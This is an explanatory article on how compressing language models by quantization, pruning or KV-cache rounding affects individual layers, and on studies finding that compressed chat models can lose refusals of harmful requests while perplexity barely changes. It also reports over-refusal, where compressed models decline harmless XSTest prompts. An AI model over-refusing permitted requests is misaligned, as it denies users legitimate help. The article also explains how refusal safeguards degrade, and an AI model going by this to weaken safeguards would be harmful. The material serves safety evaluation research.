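# Layer-wise sensitivity of language models to compression, and how safety-critical layers are identified

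## Layers, compression and refusal

Layer-wise sensitivity is the degree to which a language model's behaviour changes when one of its layers is compressed. Compression is common, and it reduces the memory and computing power a model needs, either by storing its numbers at lower precision or by deleting parts of it. According to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, the chat models that people run on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, about a quarter of the size of the originals, and the people who make these copies tend to check capability and little else. Some layers tolerate compression better than others, so engineers look for the fragile ones and keep those at higher precision. Most methods for finding them rely on the quality of the model's text. Safety researchers ask more narrowly which layers a chat model needs to keep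 refusing harmful requests, and those may be different layers.

### The residual stream

These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector of numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. A final step converts the last vector into probabilities for the next token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines models in which each layer has seven weight matrices, or modules, with four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part.

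A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$ (counting from 0 at the input) and $f_\ell$ is everything the layer computes. The vector $h_\ell$ is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer's output stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it.

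Errors behave the same way. Write $\hat h$ and $\hat f$ for the stream and the layers of the compressed model, and $\Delta h = \hat h - h$ for the error. Then

$$\Delta h_{\ell+1} = \Delta h_\ell + \underbrace{\hat f_\ell(\hat h_\ell) - f_\ell(h_\ell)}_{\Delta u_\ell}$$

The term $\Delta u_\ell$ combines the layer's own rounding with its response to an input that earlier layers have shifted. In a 32-layer model, an error from layer 3 passes through 28 more layers, each of which can enlarge it, shrink it or leave it unchanged, while an error from layer 31 goes straight to the output step.

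How bad can this get? *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives a worst case:

$$\|\Delta h_L\| \le \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \varepsilon_\ell \prod_{m=\ell+1}^{L-1} (1+K_m)$$

where $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the largest error that layer $\ell$ introduces by itself and $K_m$ caps how strongly the output of compressed layer $m$ responds to a change in its input. If every $K_m$ were 0.1 in a 32-layer model, the bound would multiply an error from layer 0 by $1.1^{31}$, about 19, and an error from the last layer by 1.

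On this reasoning the earliest layers ought always to be the fragile ones, but real models stay well clear of the worst case. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to a 4-bit format, did the same to an untrained copy with random weights, and tracked the error through all 64 layers. The weights themselves suffered almost identical rounding error in both, yet the untrained network ended with 5.5 times as much error in its stream. The difference comes largely from the last term of

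$$\|\Delta h_{\ell+1}\|^2 = \|\Delta h_\ell\|^2 + \|\Delta u_\ell\|^2 + 2\langle \Delta h_\ell, \Delta u_\ell\rangle$$

which is negative when a layer's new error points against the error it inherits. In the trained model it usually does: over the first 48 layers this term cancelled about half of what the new errors would otherwise have added. To check that the cancellation mattered, the researchers made the new errors in layers 16 to 47 perpendicular to the inherited ones while keeping their size. The final error, relative to the size of the stream, nearly tripled.

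Zhou and colleagues tracked errors through Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, quantized to 3 bits. In the early, middle and late parts of the network, the error inherited from earlier layers was larger than the error each layer added. The middle layers of the smaller models amplified the inherited error, while those of the larger models mostly passed it on unchanged or reduced it slightly. Depth alone therefore does not determine which layers are fragile, so their sensitivity has to be measured.

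### Rounding numbers to a grid

Uniform quantization replaces each number with the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, writes out the symmetric version for $b$ bits:

$$s = \frac{\max|x|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right), \qquad \hat x = s\,q$$

The computer stores the small integers $q$ and the scale $s$, and multiplies them to get an approximation $\hat x$ of the original. With 4 bits the denominator is 7, so $q$ runs from −7 to 7. Rounding changes each value by at most half a grid step, $s/2$. But the largest value sets $s$ for all the values that share it, so one unusually large value raises the possible error for all of them.

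Eight values can be rounded to 4 bits with either one scale for all eight or a separate scale for each group of four.

| Original | One shared scale (s = 1.2) | Scale per group | Result with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.33 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| −0.70 | −1.2 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| 0.21 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| −0.08 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 8.40 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 8.4 |

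The outlier, 8.40, forces the shared grid to use steps of 1.2. Six of the other seven values round to zero, and −0.70 rounds to −1.2. With a separate grid for each group of four, the first four values get steps of 0.1, and rounding changes each by at most 0.03. The three values grouped with 8.40 still have steps of 1.2, so their rounding errors stay the same.

Granularity is the number of values that share a scale. One scale can cover a whole tensor (the full array of numbers), the vector of one token, one channel, or a group of, say, 64 or 128 values. Finer granularity reduces error but requires storing more scales. In the default 4-bit format that Kaya tested, which uses groups of 64, each weight takes 4.5 bits including the scales and offsets. With groups of 32, each weight takes 5 bits.

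The offsets belong to the asymmetric version of the formula, which fits the grid to the interval between the smallest and the largest value. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, use it in this form:

$$s = \frac{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}{2^b-1}, \quad z = \mathrm{round}\left(-\frac{x_{\min}}{s}\right), \quad q = \mathrm{clip}\left(\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}+z\right),\,0,\,2^b-1\right), \quad \hat x = s\,(q-z)$$

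This helps when the values are not centred on zero, because the grid no longer covers an empty range on one side. But an outlier still stretches the interval.

Very large values in a transformer's activations (the vectors it computes while running) are concentrated in a small fraction of channels, or vector coordinates. These outlier channels span a far wider range than the rest. Kaliaperumal reproduced their effect in BERT-base, an older text model with 110 million parameters, on a task with two possible answers. With 8-bit weights and activations and one scale for each activation tensor, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 54.3%, little better than guessing. Setting the scale by the 99.9th percentile, which clips the most extreme values, lowered accuracy slightly further, to 50.5%, so the large values seem to carry information that the model needs. This result from one small classifier shows how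 the failure works, but not how common it is in current chat models. For refusal, Xu and colleagues argue that the choice of remedy depends on whether the channels that matter are themselves outliers or are ordinary channels that share a scale with an outlier.

### Kinds of compression

Weight quantization rounds the stored matrices once, before the model runs, so the rounding error is fixed, though its effect varies with the input. Activation quantization rounds vectors while the model is running, so the error itself depends on the input.

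KV-cache quantization compresses one set of activations, the keys and values used in attention. To produce a new token, the attention part of each layer uses a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token. Serving software keeps these vectors in memory, as the KV cache, because recomputing them at every step would be slow. The cache can take up more memory than the model's weights. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OPT-30B, whose weights take 60 GB at 16 bits, while the cache for 128 simultaneous sequences of 1,024 tokens takes 180 GB. Quantizing the cache doesn't change the weights, and the error it introduces enters each layer only through attention. A layer can therefore tolerate weight quantization well and cache quantization badly, or the reverse.

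Pruning sets individual weights to zero or removes whole structures such as neurons, attention heads, channels or layers. Removing layer $\ell$ amounts to setting $f_\ell$ to zero in the update formula, which leaves $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell$. The next layer still receives a vector of the right size, so a transformer can run with a layer missing. Ma and colleagues point out that the loss should be small if the missing layer added little to the stream.

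For weights, three quantization methods come up again and again:

- Round-to-nearest applies the rounding formula as it stands.
- GPTQ rounds a matrix piece by piece and adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset the error, using sample text as a guide.
- AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) uses sample text to find the weights that large activations multiply, and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less.

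Quantization methods can give very different results at the same nominal bit width. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of above-chance accuracy that models retain after compression. Going from 4 bits to 3 lowered that share by a median of 43.7 percentage points with round-to-nearest, 12.7 with GPTQ and 10.8 with AWQ.

### Perplexity and refusal

The usual check on a compressed model is perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts a reference text of $N$ tokens:

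$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and researchers often report a compressed model's perplexity as a ratio to the original model's. In Kaya's tests, a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.038 units of log-likelihood per token on the original model's own harmless replies. That multiplies perplexity on those replies by about 1.04, which most engineers would consider almost no damage.

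A refusal is a reply that declines the request. Perplexity on ordinary text does not measure refusal, because a compressed model can predict an encyclopaedia article as well as before and still answer a harmful request that the original declined. Testing refusal requires generating replies and judging them. Some researchers search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Xu and colleagues used WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, whose labels matched those of human annotators on 94% of 200 replies. Their annotation rules count garbled text that does not fulfil the request as a refusal, so a model that produces nonsense after compression can look safe by this measure.

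Over-refusal is the opposite fault, in which a model declines a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The test set XSTest consists largely of safe requests like this one that resemble unsafe ones. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, define the refusal rate as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the over-refusal rate as the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Reporting one rate without the other makes little sense, because a compressed model can refuse more harmful requests by refusing more of everything, without becoming better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

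Refusal also appears to have a compact internal basis. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, refusal depends on how far the residual stream points along a single direction. Later work complicates this. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025, one finding that many directions can govern refusal and the other that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of eleven sets of prompts that call for a refusal or wrongly provoke one. In Gemma-2-9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Even so, a few directions make up only a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions.

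This suggests how compression could harm refusal without affecting perplexity. An error may be small compared with the whole vector but large compared with the signal along those few directions. Xu and colleagues base their account on this idea. Kaya's results give some reason for caution. Rounding to 4 bits moved two models along the refusal direction, but other compressed builds also moved along it with no change in their refusals, so this movement did not predict whether behaviour would change.

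### The conditional flip rate

To count the refusals that compression destroys, Xu and colleagues look only at requests that the full-precision model refuses, and ask what share of them the compressed model answers. For a set $D$ of requests,

$$\text{conditional flip rate} = \frac{\#\{x \in D : \text{original refuses } x \text{ and compressed model answers } x\}}{\#\{x \in D : \text{original refuses } x\}}$$

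Suppose the original model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests. The compressed copy answers 12 of those 80 and refuses 8 of the 20 that the original answered. The conditional flip rate is 12/80, or 15%, although the overall refusal rate falls only from 80% to 76%. The conditional flip rate captures lost refusals that new refusals partly offset in the overall rate. But because it ignores those new refusals, it can make ordinary instability look like damage.

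Kaya measured that instability with 8-bit copies, whose likelihood on reference text was practically the same as the original's. In a test where many replies were close to the boundary between refusing and complying, the judged label changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts in three small models. Changes in the two directions nearly cancelled, so the overall refusal rate did not shift significantly. When a small perturbation alters one early word, the rest of the reply can change too. A conditional flip rate of a few percent is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for a nearly lossless copy on the same prompts.

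### What a claim about a sensitive layer must name

"Layer 3 is sensitive" means nothing until the speaker names the compression, the measure and the starting point.

Bit width alone does not specify how a model was compressed. Xu and colleagues ranked layers by lost refusals under two ways of rounding the KV cache, one with a single scale for the layer's whole tensor and one with a scale and offset for each token. The rankings agreed only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.50, where 1 means the same order. If changing the rounding method can reorder the layers this much, a ranking obtained by rounding the cache is weak evidence of how layers would rank when the weights are rounded, and even weaker evidence for pruning.

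The choice of measure matters because rounding the same weights harms some abilities more than others. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Llama-3-8B quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ kept 85% of its above-chance accuracy on common-sense questions and 58% on knowledge questions. These figures are for the whole model, but they suggest that a layer ranking based on one ability, or on perplexity, may not carry over to refusal.

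Single-layer scans and restoration tests can disagree about which layers matter because they start from different models. A single-layer scan compresses one layer of a full-precision model and measures the damage. A restoration test returns one layer of a fully compressed model to higher precision and measures the recovery. If either of two layers is enough to produce a refusal, compressing one alone changes nothing, so the scan shows no damage from either, but restoring either one in the fully compressed model brings the refusals back. If refusal needs both layers intact, the scan shows damage from each, but restoring only one recovers nothing. The cancellation that Chen and colleagues measured is another reason to expect disagreement. In a fully compressed model, a layer's new error partly offsets the error it inherits, whereas in a single-layer scan the compressed layer inherits no error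 to offset.

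## Tests of whole compressed models: does quality predict safety?

An engineer who ranks layers by perplexity assumes that compression that preserves fluency also preserves refusal. The simplest way to test this is to compress a whole model and measure both its quality and its refusal.

### Quantized weights

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and precision. The six models have roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters and come from four families. Thirty-four compressed copies have nominal widths from 2 to 8 bits and use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Five more use AWQ and six use GPTQ, all at 4 bits. The remaining six combinations are the baselines.

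Each case went through 735 quality prompts, covering tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code. Two of the quality scores measure how closely a reply matches a reference answer: BERTScore compares word vectors, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words the two share. A third score measures coherence. The 468 safety prompts consist of harmful requests from AdvBench, jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past a refusal), and two sets that test truthfulness and social bias.

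Kadadekar calls a case a hidden danger if quality stays within 2 points of the baseline, or improves, while refusals fall by at least 10 points. Nine cases meet this definition, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies.

| Model | Method | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
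| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |

In two other copies, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, quality and refusals both declined, so a quality check would have detected the problem. The two copies of Qwen2.5-7B did not meet the definition.

The exact losses in the table are uncertain because they depend on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar counted them in two ways, by matching stock phrases and with a judge model, Gemma 3 12B. By the judge's labels, the largest change was 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ, still severe but smaller than the table's 61.8 and 68.2. For 3-bit GGUF copies the largest change was 8.2 points, so the one 3-bit copy on the danger list, a Llama-3.2-1B with a listed loss of 13.6 points, would fall below the 10-point cut-off.

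Oddly, the most common 4-bit GGUF format changed refusals by at most 2.7 points by the judge's labels, compared with more than 50 for AWQ and GPTQ at the same nominal width. Some of that gap could come from software, because llama.cpp ran the GGUF copies, other programs ran the AWQ and GPTQ copies, and each model has only one baseline.

Kadadekar found no quality measure that reliably predicted safety across models. All 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. BERTScore and refusal rate, for example, correlated positively in three models and negatively in the other three. Each correlation rests on a handful of copies, so some of these splits would occur by chance. The wording of refusals was a better signal, because copies that refused less also opened their refusals in more varied ways. A score built from four such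 features flagged all ten cases of concern (the nine hidden dangers and a near miss) and put 23 of the 45 compressed copies in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar fitted the score to those same 45 copies, so it may not work as well on others.

In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) found a smaller loss of refusals in a model whose accuracy barely changed. They quantized five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GPTQ and gave them 450 harmful medical requests. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B refused 30.7% of the requests, down from 37.3%, a loss of about a sixth of its refusals. Its accuracy on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam fell from 59.6% to 58.9%. Llama-3.1-8B lost 23% of its score on open-ended clinical conversations but refused slightly more of the harmful requests.

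This evidence is fairly weak. A fall of 6.6 points on 450 requests is only about two standard errors if the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples, and the replies were classified by keyword. Some of the accuracy scores were also at or below chance, so they could hardly reveal damage. The 6.6-point fall would not have counted as a hidden danger under Kadadekar's 10-point rule, so the two results for Qwen2.5-7B are compatible.

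### Quantized KV caches

Xu and colleagues rounded the KV cache rather than the weights, using a separate scale and offset for each token. They tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the full-precision value, and its flip rate is the conditional flip rate on the 520 AdvBench requests.

| Model | Perplexity, 4-bit | Flips, 4-bit | Perplexity, 3-bit | Flips, 3-bit | Flips, 2-bit |
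|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6,900× | 90.3% | 10,700× | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.03× | 15.2% | 1.35× | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.10× | 10.6% | 2.58× | 11.4% | 93.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.03× | 5.4% | 1.26× | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.19× | 4.8% | 4.95× | 43.7% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1.09× | 3.7% | 9.06× | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 1.03× | 1.8% | 2.40× | 2.4% | 87.2% |
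| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12× | 0.8% | 4.81× | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.02× | 0.2% | 1.52× | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 1.10× | 0.2% | 3.63× | 1.2% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1.02× | 0.0% | 1.20× | 1.2% | 50.0% |

Every model loses at least half of its refusals at 2 bits, but the models differ widely at higher bit widths. Xu and colleagues place the start of collapse at 6 bits for Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 for Mistral-7B, 3 for DeepSeek-7B, and 2 for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They don't apply one fixed threshold for collapse, and Mistral-7B's 15.2% loss is far smaller than Qwen-2.5-7B's 90.3%.

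Compressing Qwen-2.5-7B to 6 bits raises its perplexity from 6.5 to 1,803, easily a large enough change to reveal the damage. The compressed model's pass rate on a test of following formatting instructions also drops from 69.5% to 16.8%, so compression has impaired much more than refusal.

Mistral-7B is the paper's main example of a silent failure. With a 4-bit cache, its perplexity rises only from 5.22 to 5.37, but it answers 15.2% of the requests it used to refuse. With an 8-bit cache, which leaves perplexity unchanged, it answers 2.7% of them, so ordinary instability explains only a small part of the 15.2%. The overall refusal rate barely moves, from 63.1% to 61.9%, because the 4-bit copy drops 50 refusals and adds 44 new ones. Rounding changed which requests this model refuses much more than how many. Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a better example of a real loss of refusals, since its refusal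 rate falls from 91.9% to 74.6%. However, its perplexity also rises by a quarter, which an engineer might well notice.

Perplexity does not fully predict the loss of refusals, as a comparison of two models shows most clearly. At 3 bits, perplexity rises nearly fivefold in both Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, but Phi loses 43.7% of its refusals and Llama loses 1.7%.

The 3-bit copy of Llama shows the reverse of a silent failure: its text is poor, but its refusals of harmful prompts are intact. However, it also refuses 30.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 7.6%, so it kept those refusals partly because it refuses more prompts of every kind.

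Most of these tests simulate a low-precision cache by rounding values and converting them straight back to 16 bits. Xu and colleagues also tested a real serving system by running Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a program for serving models, with its cache in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The spacing between FP8 values grows with their size. The e4m3 version has eight steps between one power of two and the next, and e5m2 has four. Of the 99 requests that the model refused with a 16-bit cache, it answered 7 with e4m3 and 30 with e5m2. The simulated 8-bit cache, which used evenly spaced values, had flipped 0.2% of refusals, so Xu and colleagues estimated that e5m2 was roughly 150 times worse. The vLLM test shows that an 8-bit cache does not guarantee that refusals are preserved, but it used only 100 prompts and one model, the most fragile of the eleven, so it is weak evidence about how other models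 would fare.

### When refusal holds or increases

Many compressed models keep their refusals. In Kadadekar's tests, GGUF copies at 5 bits or more changed refusals by at most 2.7 points by the judge's labels. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), an early audit by Hong and colleagues, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved trustworthiness. Kaya lists six audits from 2024 to 2026, including Hong's and Kadadekar's, in which quantization increased refusals for some models and methods and reduced them for others. None of the six compared quantization with another disturbance of the same size, so they can't show whether these effects are specific to rounding or would follow from any similarly small damage to the weights.

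The effect can also change direction within one model. Mistral-Small-24B refuses 63.4% of the requests in HarmBench, another collection of harmful prompts. This rate rises to 67.8% with the cache at 4 bits and 78.1% at 3 bits, then falls to 50.0% at 2 bits. The increase at 3 bits is hardly a gain in safety, because refusals of safe XSTest prompts also rise, from 12.0% to 22.4%.

Quantization does not consistently raise or lower over-refusal. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models refused on average 18.6% of safe XSTest prompts at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But over-refusal rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two other models also changed significantly, one in each direction. None of the changes at 8 bits was significant.

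Some evidence suggests that quality predicts safety. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) quantized both weights and activations to 4 bits. Among the six existing methods they tried on Llama-3.1-8B, those with lower perplexity mostly scored higher on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety, although they present their results as proof that perplexity and safety diverge. SafetyBench accuracy is 57.5% for the method with a perplexity of 8.29 and 51.6% for the one with 9.22. It falls below 38% for the two methods whose perplexity exceeds 60, although the one with a perplexity of 118 scores slightly better than the other (37.5% against 36.6%). Their own method, which adds a safety term to the quantization objective, also departs from the order, scoring 60.1% at a perplexity of 8.41. So within one model, perplexity can separate bad methods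 from good ones. But a model can answer SafetyBench's questions correctly and still comply with a harmful request.

### Judges and prompt sets

All of these refusal figures depend on automatic counting. For one 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, Kadadekar's phrase matching and judge model gave refusal rates 65 points apart, a gap larger than nearly every loss in the study. Judge models agree with each other much more closely. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with Gemma on 89.9%, and most disagreements were over harmful replies that came with disclaimers. Kadadekar reports that all ten cases of concern remained under the second judge, which is hard to reconcile with the 8.2-point maximum for 3-bit copies. Xu and colleagues compared WildGuard with another classifier, Llama-Guard-3, on 200 replies and found 93% agreement, with the disagreements split evenly in both directions.

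A judge error rate of 6 or 7% is harmless when a compressed model loses half its refusals. It matters more when the flip rate is only a few percent, unless the judge makes the same mistake on the replies of both the original and compressed models.

The labels "refuses" and "complies" poorly describe a model that produces garbled text. Qwen-2.5-7B with a 4-bit cache has a perplexity of about 45,000, so its replies are probably close to nonsense. WildGuard classifies it as refusing only 10% of AdvBench's harmful requests but 97.2% of XSTest's safe ones. A model that had only become less cautious would not refuse nearly every safe prompt. Human annotators found almost the same flip rate on harmful requests, 90.5%, so WildGuard's errors alone do not explain the result.

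The choice of prompts also changes the figures. With a 4-bit cache, Phi-3.5-mini loses 4.8% of its refusals on AdvBench and 15.8% on HarmBench. On a set of 19 direct requests that Xu and colleagues wrote, it loses 5 of 18 refusals, or 28%, but with so few requests, one reply moves the rate by more than 5 points. The sets also differ in difficulty. AdvBench's requests are blunt, and Phi refuses 97% of them at full precision, compared with 63% for HarmBench. Compression should reverse borderline refusals more easily, so a test on blunt requests alone probably understates the damage.

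### From whole models to layers

Compressing a whole model changes every layer at once, so the 44% of refusals that Phi-3.5-mini loses at 3 bits could be due to one badly rounded layer or to small errors in thirty. Kadadekar looked inside the compressed models but could not determine which. The refusal direction stayed almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ copy, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original, even in copies that had lost most of their refusals. The neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the rest, but this excess was about the same in dangerous and safe copies.

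If compressing a whole model harms refusal more than perplexity, the two may still depend on the same layers. Suppose one layer causes most of the damage to both. Rounding it might raise perplexity by only 3% but make the model answer many requests it had narrowly refused. Ranking layers by their effect on perplexity would then put that layer first, and protecting it would preserve the refusals too. But if refusal depends on a layer that barely affects perplexity, the same ranking would leave that layer unprotected. The whole-model results fit both possibilities, and only experiments that treat layers separately can distinguish them, such as the layer-by-layer scan that Xu and colleagues ran next.

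## Sensitivity scores computed from weights, activations and gradients

Testing refusal one layer at a time in a 32-layer model with 500 harmful requests requires generating and judging 16,000 replies for each bit width. Testing every combination is impractical, because choosing 2 or 4 bits for each layer allows more than four billion versions of the model. Engineers therefore often compute a proxy score for each layer from the weights, activations or gradients of the uncompressed model, rank the layers by this score, and give the top ones more bits.

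### Scores from the weights

The cheapest scores need only the file of weights. One is reconstruction error. The engineer quantizes each matrix $W$ in layer $\ell$, converts it back to $\hat W$, and adds up the squared differences:

$$S_{\text{MSE}}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{W \in \text{layer } \ell} \|W - \hat W\|^2$$

This counts every unit of error equally, wherever it occurs. But Chen and colleagues found that similar rounding error did far less damage to their trained network than to their untrained one.

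Other scores look for outliers, since outliers stretch the rounding grid. Dumitru, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Quantization*, proposed the z-score distribution (ZD), which is the share of a layer's weights that lie more than one standard deviation $\sigma$ above the mean $\mu$:

$$\mathrm{ZD}_\ell = \frac{\#\{i : (w_i - \mu)/\sigma > 1\}}{N_\ell}$$

The paper is inconsistent about how to read this score. According to its abstract, a smaller value marks a more important layer, but its method section treats layers with more large weights as more important. The abstract's version makes better sense as a measure of outliers, because extreme values inflate $\sigma$. Among the eight numbers in the earlier rounding example, only the outlier, 8.40, lies more than one standard deviation above the mean, or 12.5% of the values. Without it, $\sigma$ falls from 2.8 to 0.41, and two of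 the remaining seven values (29%) lie more than one standard deviation above the mean. A low ZD therefore suggests a few extreme weights, and *Beyond Outliers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also gives priority to layers with low values.

Kurtosis measures extreme values more directly:

$$k(W) = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and heavier tails give higher values. The eight example numbers have a kurtosis of 5.9, or 2.1 without the outlier. KurtBoost, one of the methods Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, averages kurtosis over a layer's matrices. It first protects layers where the average changes unusually sharply from one layer to the next, then chooses the remaining layers to protect in order of kurtosis.

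Entropy-weighted quantization (EWQ), another comparison method, turns the weights of a matrix into probabilities $p_i = e^{w_i}/\sum_j e^{w_j}$ and computes $-\sum_i p_i \log(p_i + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is, for example, 0.01. Higher values are supposed to mark more sensitive layers. But most weights in a language model are close to zero, so in a matrix of 16 million weights every $p_i$ is around $6\times10^{-8}$. The logarithm is then almost exactly $\log 0.01$ for every weight, and the score is about 4.605 for any such matrix. A ranking would depend on differences many decimal places down, so it is hard to see why this formula should measure sensitivity.

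### NSDS

Zhang and colleagues argue that outliers only partly explain how sensitive a layer is to compression. When they quantized one layer at a time, perplexity rose sharply even for some layers with few outliers. Their score, NSDS (numerical and structural dual-sensitivity), also needs only the weights, but it splits each layer into parts by function.

Zhang and colleagues use the residual-stream view to divide the weight matrices into detectors, which select tokens or neurons, and writers, which add to the stream. In each attention head, the query and key matrices together determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it adds to the stream. In the feed-forward part, the input matrices determine which neurons respond, and the output matrix adds their contribution to the stream.

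Each part gets two scores. Numerical vulnerability is its excess kurtosis, $k - 3$. Structural expressiveness comes from the singular values of its matrix. Any matrix breaks down into pairs of an input direction and an output direction, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the factor by which the matrix scales a vector along the $i$-th pair. The basic formula is

$$\mathcal{E} = \Big(\sum_i \sigma_i\Big)\, e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

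The factor $e^H$ is roughly the number of directions that the matrix uses. A matrix with singular values 4 and 4 scores $8 \times 2 = 16$, while one with 7 and 1 scores $8 \times 1.46 = 11.7$.

Before applying the formula, NSDS reweights the singular values. It gives more weight to detector directions that depend strongly on a few coordinates of the stream, and to writer directions that have a large effect when projected directly onto the vocabulary. For early layers, this projection is at best a rough guide, because later layers transform what the early ones write.

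The two kinds of score have different scales, so NSDS compares each with the median across layers, divides by the typical deviation from that median, and squeezes the result into a value between 0 and 1. It then combines values with a "soft OR". For two values this is

$$P_1 + P_2 - P_1P_2$$

The soft OR combines values of 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.92, and values of 0.55 and 0.55 into 0.80, although both pairs have the same average. One high value is therefore enough to put a layer near the top of the ranking. Removing the normalization and the soft OR lowered accuracy by as much as 4.08% in Qwen2.5-14B.

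### Scores from activations

Activation scores reflect how the model uses its weights, which weight statistics do not. Computing them requires running the model on sample text, known as calibration data.

Layer input modification (LIM), also by Dumitru and colleagues, compares the vector that enters a layer with the vector that leaves it:

$$\mathrm{LIM}_\ell = -\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+1}}{\|h_\ell\|\,\|h_{\ell+1}\|}$$

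This score is the negative of the cosine similarity, so a layer that turns the stream further gets a higher score. Since $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$, the score depends on the size and direction of the layer's addition relative to the stream. If the addition is perpendicular to the stream, the cosine is 0.995 when the addition is a tenth as long as the stream and 0.894 when it is half as long. Over a varied set of prompts, *APreQEL* (2026) gives a layer a point when the cosine falls below 0.9 and takes one away otherwise. A perpendicular addition has to be nearly half as long as the stream to earn a point.

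LIM estimates how much would change if the layer were removed, and researchers use almost the same cosine to choose layers for deletion. The damage from rounding can be different, because a layer can add a small vector that is very sensitive to rounding, or a large one that barely changes at 4 bits. The score also doesn't measure which coordinates the layer changes. If a layer adds a vector that is perpendicular to the residual stream and one-twentieth as long, the cosine stays above 0.998, even if that vector supplies most of the signal along the refusal direction.

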